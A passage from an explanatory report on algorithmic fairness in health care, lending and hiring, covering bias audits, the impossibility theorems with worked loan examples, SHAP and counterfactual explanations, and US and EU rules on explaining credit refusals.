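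The definition of need probably matters most. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, describes the first step in measuring bias as asking what information an ideal algorithm would provide. If this hospital defined need as high spending, even the model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied might pass. Counting chronic conditions is better but still imperfect, because patients who seldom see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses.

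The sample size affects how often the test gives the wrong answer. Suppose the tool's true rate of passing over high-need patients is 30% in both groups. With 400 patients in each group, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 400), or about 3.2 percentage points, so chance would push the measured gap past five points about one time in eight. With only 100 patients in each group, that would happen 44% of the time, and the hospital would often withdraw a tool that treats the groups equally. If the true rates are 30% in one group and 40% in the other, a test with 400 patients in each group would detect the problem about 93% of the time. A tool with a true gap of exactly five points would fail about half its tests, however many patients the hospital included.

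To meet these numbers when one patient in ten is high-need, the hospital needs records for 4,000 Black patients and 4,000 White patients. A rural hospital may never have that many, so it would have to pool its data with other hospitals or accept a less reliable test. A clause that didn't allow for this would be either unenforceable or arbitrary.

The director of care management, as the owner, knows the programme best but may not want to shut down a tool that saves staff time, so someone else should probably check the calculation. The consequence is a return to doctors' referrals, but doctors can also select unfairly, as Shadmi and Freund found. The hospital should measure the doctors' miss rates in the same way before deciding that referrals are the better fallback.

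### Whether a code changes decisions

Even a precise clause works only if people act on it. The experiment on software developers that Mittelstadt cited directly tested whether reading a code is enough. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and had them imagine joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half the participants that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

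Each participant then read eleven short dilemmas, most adapted from questions developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". In one, they could copy work data to a personal drive to continue at home, or stay late at the office. Among the students, 27 of the 29 who had seen the code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who had not. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the eleven dilemmas.

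That evidence is weaker than it may sound. With roughly 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a shift of about 27 percentage points or more on any single dilemma, so it could have missed a modest effect. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment tested what the code added to a general appeal. Participants reported what they would do, without pressure from a manager or a deadline. McNamara and colleagues also list six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect.

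One result suggests real cases as a possible alternative. Two of the dilemmas resembled recent scandals, including Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests. Nineteen students mentioned that scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were more likely to agree to write it. The researchers didn't control which students knew about Volkswagen, so those who did may have differed in other ways. Still, a hospital could cheaply add real cases of biased scores to its staff training.

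The Volkswagen case also shows that knowing the right answer may not be enough. Engineers there raised objections with management but did not take them to the authorities. Ali, Christin and colleagues found similar obstacles when they interviewed staff who work on AI ethics at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). The staff struggled to get attention when their companies were focused on product launches. Company targets rewarded what managers could count, which put ethical concerns at a disadvantage, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. People who raised problems often took some personal risk. Interviews can't establish how common these conditions are, but they suggest that the owner in the hospital's clause needs explicit power to stop a launch.

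Hospitals may have the more basic problem that many clinicians don't know what the AI policies are. Only 27% of clinicians say they know how their organisation is handling AI governance, according to a Wolters Kluwer report that Healthcare Dive cited in 2026. Some of the rest may work under good policies, but they can hardly use a reporting channel or an override procedure they have never heard of.

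### Ethics washing

Critics accuse some organisations of "ethics washing", which means publishing principles to look responsible and discourage regulation. Corporate codes drew similar suspicion before AI guidelines did. McNamara and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Wood and Rimmer, which says such codes are popular partly because they let organisations appear ethical. In their hospital guidance, the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI openly seek to avoid regulation. They recommend voluntary incident reporting partly because it helps by "reducing the potential for introducing new regulatory requirements".

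Defenders can reply that a guideline may do good whatever the motives behind it. Wood and Rimmer also considered codes a useful starting point, and a written code can give an employee grounds to refuse an unethical instruction. Hospitals are already using AI while federal rules lag behind, so without voluntary guidance they may for now have none. There is also a reasonable case for confidential reporting, since hospitals may admit more errors if they don't expect punishment, and others can then avoid repeating them.

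This reply is more convincing about safety than about accountability. Confidential reports can help hospitals learn, but patients and journalists can't use them to find out which hospital's tool caused harm. Certification goes further because an outside body examines the hospital's process, but it is voluntary, the hospital pays for it, and the assessors don't test the tools. It would be much harder to accuse a hospital of ethics washing if it published a clause like the one above and each year's results, because outsiders could see when it missed its own limit and whether it then withdrew the tool.

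## What mathematics shows about competing definitions of fairness

If a hospital limits the difference in how often its AI misses Black and White patients who need care, it usually can't satisfy all the other common measures of fairness too. Researchers proved in 2016 and 2017 that some popular measures conflict whenever the groups have different base rates, meaning that the condition being predicted is more common in one group than in the other. Better data can't overturn these proofs, but the proofs depend on particular definitions, and much of the later debate is about whether those definitions capture fairness at all.

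### Four definitions

Suppose a bank refuses every applicant whom its model flags as a likely defaulter. The simplest definition of fairness requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Computer scientists call this statistical parity or demographic parity, and the four-fifths rule is a looser version of it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, see two flaws in this definition. The bank could meet it while choosing carefully in one group and almost at random in the other. And if default rates differ between groups, even a model that predicted every default correctly would violate it.

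Hardt and colleagues prefer equal error rates. Their definition, "equalized odds", requires a model to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group. A weaker version, "equal opportunity", requires only that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. A model that always predicts correctly meets both definitions.

A risk score is calibrated if a given score means the same risk in every group. The counterpart for a yes-or-no flag is that each group has the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who would default. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this "predictive parity". A calibrated score can still fail this test. If one group's flagged applicants mostly score just above the cut-off and the other's score far above it, a smaller share of the first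 group's flagged applicants would default.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a system should treat similar people similarly, with "similar" defined for each task. That definition is difficult to write. Suppose two loan applicants have the same income and debts, but one has a two-year gap in her credit history because she was caring for a parent. The bank must decide whether the two are similar before it can apply the fairness measure, but that is close to the question it wanted to use the measure to answer. Group measures don't require a definition of similarity, which may be why most of the mathematics concerns them.

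### Why the measures conflict

The proofs grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a US tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended about equally often in both groups. Both claims were accurate. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Chouldechova showed that when the rates differ in this way, a tool that meets the developer's standard of fairness cannot also meet the journalists' standard.

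The proof requires only the four possible outcomes of a yes-or-no prediction. For a group of N loan applicants, p is the base rate of default, FNR is the false negative rate and FPR is the false positive rate.

There are pN defaulters, and the model catches (1 − FNR) × pN of them. These true positives make up a fraction PPV of everyone flagged, so each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the number of good payers, (1 − p)N, gives

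FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the second and third factors are equal, and only p can differ. The group with the higher base rate then has the higher false positive rate. The two false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal, the model never wrongly flags a good payer, or the model catches no defaulters.

### Two groups of loan applicants

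Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B apply for loans, and 20% of group A and 10% of group B would default. In both groups, half of the applicants the bank's model flags as likely to default would do so (a positive predictive value, or PPV, of 0.5), and the model fails to flag 40% of those who would default (a false negative rate, or FNR, of 0.4).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
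| Flagged, would default | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged, would repay | 120 | 60 |
| Not flagged, would default | 80 | 40 |
| Not flagged, would repay | 680 | 840 |
| Good payers refused | 120 of 800 (15%) | 60 of 900 (6.7%) |
| Applicants approved | 760 (76%) | 880 (88%) |

In both groups, half of the people the model flags would default, so the bank can truthfully say that a flag means the same thing in each. The model also misses the same share of defaulters in each group. Yet the bank refuses good payers in group A more than twice as often as good payers in group B. Group A has twice as many defaulters, so the model flags twice as many people there, and half of those people are good payers.

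The approval rates give an impact ratio of 76/88, or 0.86, so the model passes the four-fifths test. A regulator relying on that test alone would have no reason to look further, even though a good payer in group A would have a reasonable complaint.

If the bank equalises the false positive rates, something else in the equation must change, but the bank has some choice about what.

| What the bank changes | Good payers refused (A, B) | Flagged who would default (A, B) | Defaulters missed (A, B) | Approved (A, B) |
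|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15%, 6.7% | 50%, 50% | 40%, 40% | 76%, 88% |
| Refuses more good payers in B | 15%, 15% | 50%, 31% | 40%, 40% | 76%, 80.5% |
| Approves some flagged people in A by lottery | 6.7%, 6.7% | 50%, 50% | 73%, 40% | 89%, 88% |
| Loosens the cut-off for A | 6.7%, 6.7% | 60%, 50% | 60%, 40% | 87%, 88% |
| Predicts better for A | 6.7%, 6.7% | 69%, 50% | 40%, 40% | 83%, 88% |

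The bank could make the rates equal by refusing another 75 good payers in group B, but that would help no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, which are about how a person is treated relative to others, from non-comparative ones. A good payer in group A whom the bank refuses has both kinds of complaint, and refusing more good payers in group B removes only the comparative one.

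The lottery keeps the PPV equal, but the bank approves about 133 applicants from group A whom it had flagged, and about 67 of them default on debts they can't repay. If the bank gains $2,000 on a good loan and loses $9,000 on a bad one, it loses about $467,000 on these loans. A looser cut-off does less damage because the bank approves the least risky of the flagged applicants first. (The figures in that row assume a plausible spread of scores.) But both changes treat applicants differently according to their group, which in US law raises a disparate treatment problem if the groups are defined by race or sex.

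Better prediction is the most attractive option, because the bank catches as many defaulters as before and refuses 67 fewer good payers. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, traces unequal error rates to uncertainty. When a lender can't tell applicants apart well, creditworthy people in a group with a lower average repayment rate are more likely to be refused, even if the model never sees which group they belong to. Reich contrasts affirmative action with "affirmative information", which for a bank could mean collecting records of rent payments from people with short credit histories. Hardt and colleagues make a related case for requiring equal error rates. They argue that the bank, rather than applicants, would then bear the cost of poor prediction and so have a reason to collect better data.

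### The same conflict in scores

A bank might hope to avoid the problem by using the full score instead of a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it can't. They set three conditions:

- calibration within each group, so that 30% of the people scored at 30% have the outcome
- balance for the positive class, so that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group
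- balance for the negative class, which is the same condition for people who do not have the outcome.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The loan example is enough to show why. Let x be the average score of good payers and y the average score of defaulters. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of defaulters, because each set of people scored at 30% contains 30% defaulters, and so on for every score. That gives one equation for each group:

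- group A: 800x + 200y = 200
- group B: 900x + 100y = 100

Dividing the first equation by 200 and the second by 100 gives 4x + y = 1 and 9x + y = 1. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 5x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1. Every good payer would have to score 0% and every defaulter 100%, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and many other values of x and y would work.

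Equal average scores across whole groups also conflict with calibration. Calibrated scores average 20% in group A and 10% in group B because those are the groups' default rates.

The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including an underwriter's judgement, so a bank can't avoid it by going back to human decisions. Removing all information about group membership from the data doesn't help either. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), if base rates differ and a developer removes group information both overall and among people with the same outcome, the remaining data can't help predict the outcome.

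The proof assumes a yes-or-no outcome, but some models predict an amount, such as a patient's spending next year. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that, for such models, differences at one level of the outcome can cancel differences at another, so the conflict is certain only under extra conditions. One such condition is that a group's share of patients rises or falls steadily with spending.

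### When nearly equal is good enough

Few organisations need rates that match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied what is possible when the false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV may each differ slightly between groups. They calculated that many combinations are workable with a five-point margin and base rates less than 20 points apart. They then searched five real datasets for lists of people that met all three limits. In 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and group, at least one list length met them. Every length worked in loan data from Taiwan, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted. No length worked for a Ukrainian school-leavers' German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones.

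These results don't contradict the theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly meeting the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Bell and colleagues showed that these approximations can be loose enough to be useful. However, their search picked the lists using the true outcomes, which a bank doesn't know when it decides. They showed that fair lists exist, but not how to find a model that produces one.

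A five-point margin can also allow a large relative difference when the rates are low. Suppose the bank loosens its cut-off for group A slightly, so that the model flags 110 defaulters and 90 good payers in that group. The PPV is now 55% in group A and 50% in group B, the FNR is 45% and 40%, and the false positive rate is 11.3% and 6.7%. All three gaps are within five points, so the model passes, but the bank refuses good payers in group A about 1.7 times as often as in group B. A guideline that sets a margin in percentage points should probably limit the ratio as well.

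### People, coins and rooms

Philosophers have asked whether a fair model needs to meet all these measures. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) lists eleven of them and argues that ten are not necessary for fairness, using an imaginary case in which nobody could plausibly be treating anyone unfairly.

Each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coins will land heads. The obvious method is to use the label as the score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly their labelled rates, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

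| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The method makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even and so harder to predict. It ignores which room people are in, and no other method could do better. Hedden concludes that the method is perfectly fair even though it fails every measure except calibration. If calibration failed, the same score would mean different things for people in different rooms.

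This shows that unequal error rates can't prove unfairness on their own. It is less clear whether it tells us much about lending or hiring. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply by four researchers, who argue that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden also accepts that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and affects the features a model uses. He agrees that unequal error rates may still be evidence that something is wrong.

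Hedden's method is the best one possible, because the label contains everything anyone could know about a coin, but a bank's model is almost never the best possible. If it makes more mistakes about people with short credit histories, the bank could often have looked for more information or for a less discriminatory alternative. Hedden's argument is a defense for a bank that has done all it could, but unequal error rates are a good reason to ask whether it has.

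Calibration alone is also a weak safeguard. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores people only by neighbourhood, deliberately ignoring income and credit history. If people of different races default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in poorer areas. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by district.

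### Weighing the consequences

Corbett-Davies and Goel think the better course is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everyone. This is a kind of individual fairness in which "similar" means similarly risky. The cut-off should come from the costs and benefits of each outcome. For a loan, their formula amounts to

cut-off = (gain from a good loan + harm of refusing a good payer) / (gain from a good loan + harm of refusing a good payer + loss from a bad loan)

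If a bank ignores its applicants' interests, the cut-off for refusing a loan is its break-even risk of default, which is 10% if it gains $1,000 from a repaid loan and loses $9,000 from a default. If being turned down costs a good payer $1,000, the cut-off rises to 2,000/11,000, or 18%. If a default also costs the borrower $5,000, the cut-off falls to 12.5%. The ethical choice is mostly about whose losses to count, and a bank can satisfy any of the group measures without making that choice openly.

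*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) tests this approach against equal rates in a medical case. It uses survey data on 18,000 US adults to estimate the risk of diabetes. Screening is worthwhile above a risk of about 1.5%. With that cut-off, doctors would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients. To screen 85% of each group instead, doctors would need a cut-off of about 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they need, and some White patients would have a test they don't need. Equal false negative rates would require almost the same cut-offs and do similar harm.

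Ignoring race didn't solve the problem either. A model that left out race underestimated the risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for White patients. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would have gone without a worthwhile test, and about 9% of White patients would have had an unnecessary one. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons to keep race out of diagnosis, such as avoiding the idea that race is biological destiny, but doing so makes predictions less accurate for patients in every group.

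Diabetes screening is a favourable case for this view because a health system can afford to test everyone who would benefit. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a single cut-off is less convincing when places are limited, when mistakes harm some people more than others, or when one decision affects other people. Care programmes and job vacancies have limited places, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a similar problem, a fixed budget for free rides to court. Allocating the rides to maximise appearances produced 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving half the rides to Black residents, who on average lived farther away, produced 710. No formula can settle whether the more even split justifies 20 fewer appearances.

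Someone therefore has to state a preference. In *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021), stakeholders first say which outcomes they prefer, and a program then searches for the policy that best satisfies those preferences. For example, lenders might want to lend to people who will repay and also want similar lending rates across neighbourhoods. In *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), the parties look at the available trade-offs before they choose. Both methods make the value judgement explicit, but neither determines who should take part or how much weight each person's preferences should get. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) identify uncertainty, subjectivity and the difficulty of adding up different people's interests as persistent problems for any ethics based on outcomes.

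A guideline that sets cut-offs by their consequences is also harder to audit. An auditor with the data can check whether two groups' false negative rates differ by more than five points. It is much harder to check a bank's estimate of how much a refusal harms the applicant, and the bank has an interest in keeping that estimate low. A sensible compromise might be to choose the cut-off by its consequences but still publish each group's error rates, so that outsiders can ask about large gaps.

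### When the base rates are the problem

All the conflicts described so far start from a difference between groups, which some critics object to treating as a fixed fact. One objection is that the recorded rates are wrong, for example because a hospital's records understate illness among people who get less care. In that case, the model needs a better measure of the outcome.

In the other version, the figures are right but their cause is at fault. If group A defaults more often because past discrimination left its members with lower savings, an accurate model passes the effects of that history on to new applicants. Bell and colleagues hold that differences in base rates ultimately come from social biases. Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that justice has no natural formulation in a purely predictive framework. A table of predictions and outcomes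 can show that group A defaults twice as often, but not whether that is anyone's fault or who ought to bear the cost.

Hedden agrees that the injustice may lie in society, but concludes that the best remedy may then be to leave the model alone and either change something else, such as taxes, or use a different cut-off for each group. Hedden compares this to a city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour. If the charge is hard on poor drivers, the city can keep it and cut their income tax. A government can do this because it controls both policies, but a bank or an employer can't change the tax system. A person it refuses today also gets no help from a reform that may never pass.

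A stronger argument for asking the bank itself to act is that its decisions affect future base rates. People who can't borrow may find it harder to start a business or build up savings. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. But some borrowers might be unable to repay, which would damage their credit and make the gap worse, so the argument depends on evidence about how the borrowers fare.

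Equalizing base rates in the data rather than in the world is less promising. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. Conventional measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

### Which error matters most in each field

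The choice of fairness measure depends on what happens to the people a model flags. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold.

For a health care programme that gives extra help to high-risk patients, the natural measure to watch is the gap in false negative rates, because a false negative leaves a high-risk patient without that help. For a model that an insurer uses to flag claims for refusal, the natural measure is the gap in false positive rates, because a false positive can lead the insurer to refuse a valid claim. One hospital group could reasonably need different measures for two models that use the same records.

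In lending, the false positive rate is the strongest candidate for a fairness measure because it captures how often people who would have repaid are denied loans. Equal opportunity, as Hardt and colleagues define it, addresses the same concern. But a lender that tracks only this rate can lower it by approving more applicants, including some who will default, so it should also track defaults among approved borrowers. Calibration matters more when the lender uses the score to set interest rates than when it only approves or denies loans, because a group whose risk the model overstates will pay too much.

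Hiring is the hardest case because employers can rarely count their most serious error, which is rejecting someone who would have done the job well. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that, in general, equal error rates require reliable data on outcomes, while selection rates do not, and that many legal and professional frameworks use selection rates. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment. They may be popular in hiring as much because outcome data are missing as because people agree that they are the fairest measure.

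The main guidelines for the three fields give limited help with this choice. WHO's equity principle for health doesn't rank the two errors, and a lender could cite either error rate, or calibration, to justify a gap under Singapore's FEAT principles for finance. In US hiring, the four-fifths rule compares groups' selection rates. Chouldechova notes that the testing profession widely accepts calibration, which it calls freedom from predictive bias, as its standard. An employer that applies both may find that its test predicts performance equally well for each group, but that one group's selection rate is still less than four-fifths of the highest group's.

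A 2019 bill in Idaho would have required the tools that courts use before trial to have equal error rates across groups, according to Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) in an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. The bill didn't pass. If it had, any imperfect tool used on groups with different base rates would have had to give up either calibration or the single cut-off that treats equally risky defendants alike.

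## What can be disclosed about a model and explained about a decision

A rejected loan applicant can't calculate the bank's false positive rate, and a hospital that buys a risk score usually can't see how the developer built it. They depend on what developers and deployers disclose. Guidelines use the word "transparency" for three kinds of disclosure: notice that AI played a part in a decision, facts about the model, and reasons for a decision about one person. The facts about the model cover what it predicts, whose records the developer used and how often it is wrong, and they are the same for everyone it scores.

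An organisation can provide any of these without the others. A bank that says it "uses AI to assess applications" has given notice, but a refused applicant learns nothing that would help them challenge the refusal. Notice still matters because people can't ask about a system if they don't know it exists.

### Two explanations of one refusal

Reasons are the hardest of the three to provide, because a model can have several correct explanations for the same result. Suppose a bank's model estimates the risk of default on a $10,000 loan from only two inputs, income and the number of recent credit applications. The bank refuses anyone whose risk is 10% or more. These are some of the model's estimates:

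| Income | One recent application | Five recent applications |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 9% | 14% |
| $34,000 | 8% | 12% |
| $40,000 | 6% | 9% |
| $50,000 | 4% | 6% |

An applicant who earns $30,000 and has made five recent applications has a risk of 14%, so the bank refuses the loan.

Shapley values are one way to explain the refusal, because they divide a score among the inputs that produced it. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them in 2017 into SHAP, now a popular tool for explaining models. The method starts with a comparison applicant, swaps in the real applicant's details one at a time, and records how much each swap changes the risk. Suppose the comparison applicant is average, earns $50,000, has made one application and has a risk of 4%.

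- If income goes in first, the risk rises from 4% to 9%, and the applications then take it to 14%. Each input adds 5 points.
- If the applications go in first, the risk rises from 4% to 6%, and income then takes it to 14%. The applications add 2 points and income adds 8.

An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Income gets (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5 points and the applications get (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. These add up to the 10-point gap between the average applicant and this one, and income accounts for most of it. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations of swapped and unswapped details, so software usually estimates the averages. It also tends to use many comparison applicants instead of one.

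The main reason depends on the comparison. If the bank instead uses someone who narrowly qualified, with an income of $34,000, one recent application and a risk of 8%, the same arithmetic attributes 1.5 points to income and 4.5 to recent applications, so the applications become the main reason.

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the applicant's details that would have altered the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach in 2017 to give people useful information without making a company reveal its model. In the table, this applicant's risk would fall to 9% with either one application instead of five or an income of $40,000 instead of $30,000. To decide which change is smaller, the bank has to compare dollars with applications. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies. If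 incomes typically vary by $15,000 and applications by one, the income change comes to 0.67 and the applications change to 4, so the bank would tell the applicant about income. But the bank might reasonably consider only changes that a person could make within a few months, in which case it would mention the applications.

| Method | The bank's choice | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Compare with an average applicant | Income |
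| Shapley values | Compare with someone who narrowly qualified | Recent applications |
| Counterfactual | Measure changes by typical variation | Income |
| Counterfactual | Consider only changes the applicant can soon make | Recent applications |

All four explanations are accurate, but an applicant who receives one cannot know that the bank could have given another.

The two methods also measure different things. Low income accounts for 1.5 points of this applicant's extra risk compared with the person who narrowly qualified. Yet with an income of $34,000, the applicant would still have had a risk of 12% and no loan. Carlos Fernández-Loría, Foster Provost and Xintian Han showed in 2020 that an input with a large share of the score may have no effect on the decision. A weakness of counterfactuals is that they assume everything else stays the same. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan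 pointed out in the same year that someone who changes jobs to earn more will also have spent less time with their current employer, which a lender may count against them.

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for a 2022 paper, and 84% had come across conflicting results from different explanation methods in their daily work. The researchers then ran six popular methods on the same models, including some built from German credit records, and found that the methods often ranked different inputs as the most important. Practitioners mostly settled such conflicts with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

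A dishonest developer could hide a model's discrimination from the tools used to explain its decisions. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that scored real people by race or sex, yet SHAP and a similar tool attributed the results to harmless inputs. This works because the tools test a model on artificial combinations of details, which the model can learn to recognise and treat differently. An explanation that a company generates about its own model is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't discriminate.

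### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the person reading it can't tell which. If it matched every time, the organisation could use the explanation in place of the model.

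Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences, but on data from Florida it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the proprietary tool behind the dispute over error rates. Anyone who reads the rules can see that they treat men and women differently, which US law prohibits in lending models.

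Several comparisons suggest that readable models are often nearly as accurate as opaque ones. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported one in 2015, using records of patients with pneumonia. Their model used a separate graph to score each input, then added up the scores, with a few extra terms for pairs of inputs. It ranked patients by risk of death slightly better than a random forest, a standard opaque method (0.86 against 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The graphs also showed that the model had wrongly learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had saved many of them. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger, but doctors who can see the error can remove it.

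Credit data gave a similar result. In 2018, the scoring company FICO ran a contest for explaining opaque credit models. Rudin's team submitted a readable model and reported accuracy within about one percentage point of the best opaque models. Sven Kruschel and colleagues later compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard methods on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

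These results are for data in tables, with inputs that people already understand, such as income or blood pressure. They don't carry over to scans, doctors' notes or covering letters, where opaque networks do much better. A small loss of accuracy can also matter at scale, since one percentage point over a million loan applications is 10,000 more mistakes. Still, a lender or hospital that scores people from a fixed list of inputs should probably have to try a readable model first and show how much accuracy it would lose by using it.

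Even when a model is readable, its user may have to choose which reason to give for a decision. The bank's two-input model fits in a small table, but the bank could still attribute a denial to either income or recent applications.

### The reasons a US lender must give

For decades, US lenders have had to choose which reasons to give the applicants they refuse. WBK's *CFPB Addresses Adverse Action Notices Resulting from AI Credit Models* explains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to notify these applicants and give specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the principal reasons, and a lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

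Under the commentary, lenders can also choose how to pick the reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or of those who barely passed. These are roughly the two comparisons in the Shapley example, so the bank could lawfully name either income or recent applications. The bank doesn't have to tell the applicant what would have changed the result.

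Many lenders use a sample form that comes with Regulation B. It lists 23 common reasons for refusal and has a space for another, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials*. A complex model may rely on something that isn't on the list, such as how often a person tops up their phone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, took the position in a policy statement, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific reasons for its credit decisions. A second statement, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), added that lenders may not rely on the form's reasons when these don't accurately describe why they refused someone.

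The law firm Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) argues that the second circular departed from existing law, created legal uncertainty and showed hostility to new technology, and that the CFPB issued it without asking for public comment. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

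Lenders must still give specific reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from the act and Regulation B, which apply to every model, however complex. Under the regulation's appendix, ticking the closest reason on the form isn't enough if the lender didn't use that factor. Covington's complaint about substance looks weak on this point, though its complaint about the lack of consultation is fair. Lenders have lost a clear statement of how their regulator applied the rule to AI, and applicants may find it harder to get the rule enforced.

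No federal law gives rejected job applicants, or patients left off a care programme's list, a comparable general right to reasons.

### Explanations under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all three fields, but its strongest rights apply only to certain automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person get human review, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

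A company could try to avoid both articles by splitting the decision with another company. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a loan after Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. If that were right, the bureau would owe no explanation, and the bank couldn't provide one because it didn't know how the score worked.

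The EU Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, when it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A developer can therefore owe duties to people who have never been its customers. But if the lender's underwriters regularly approve people with poor scores, the bureau can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply.

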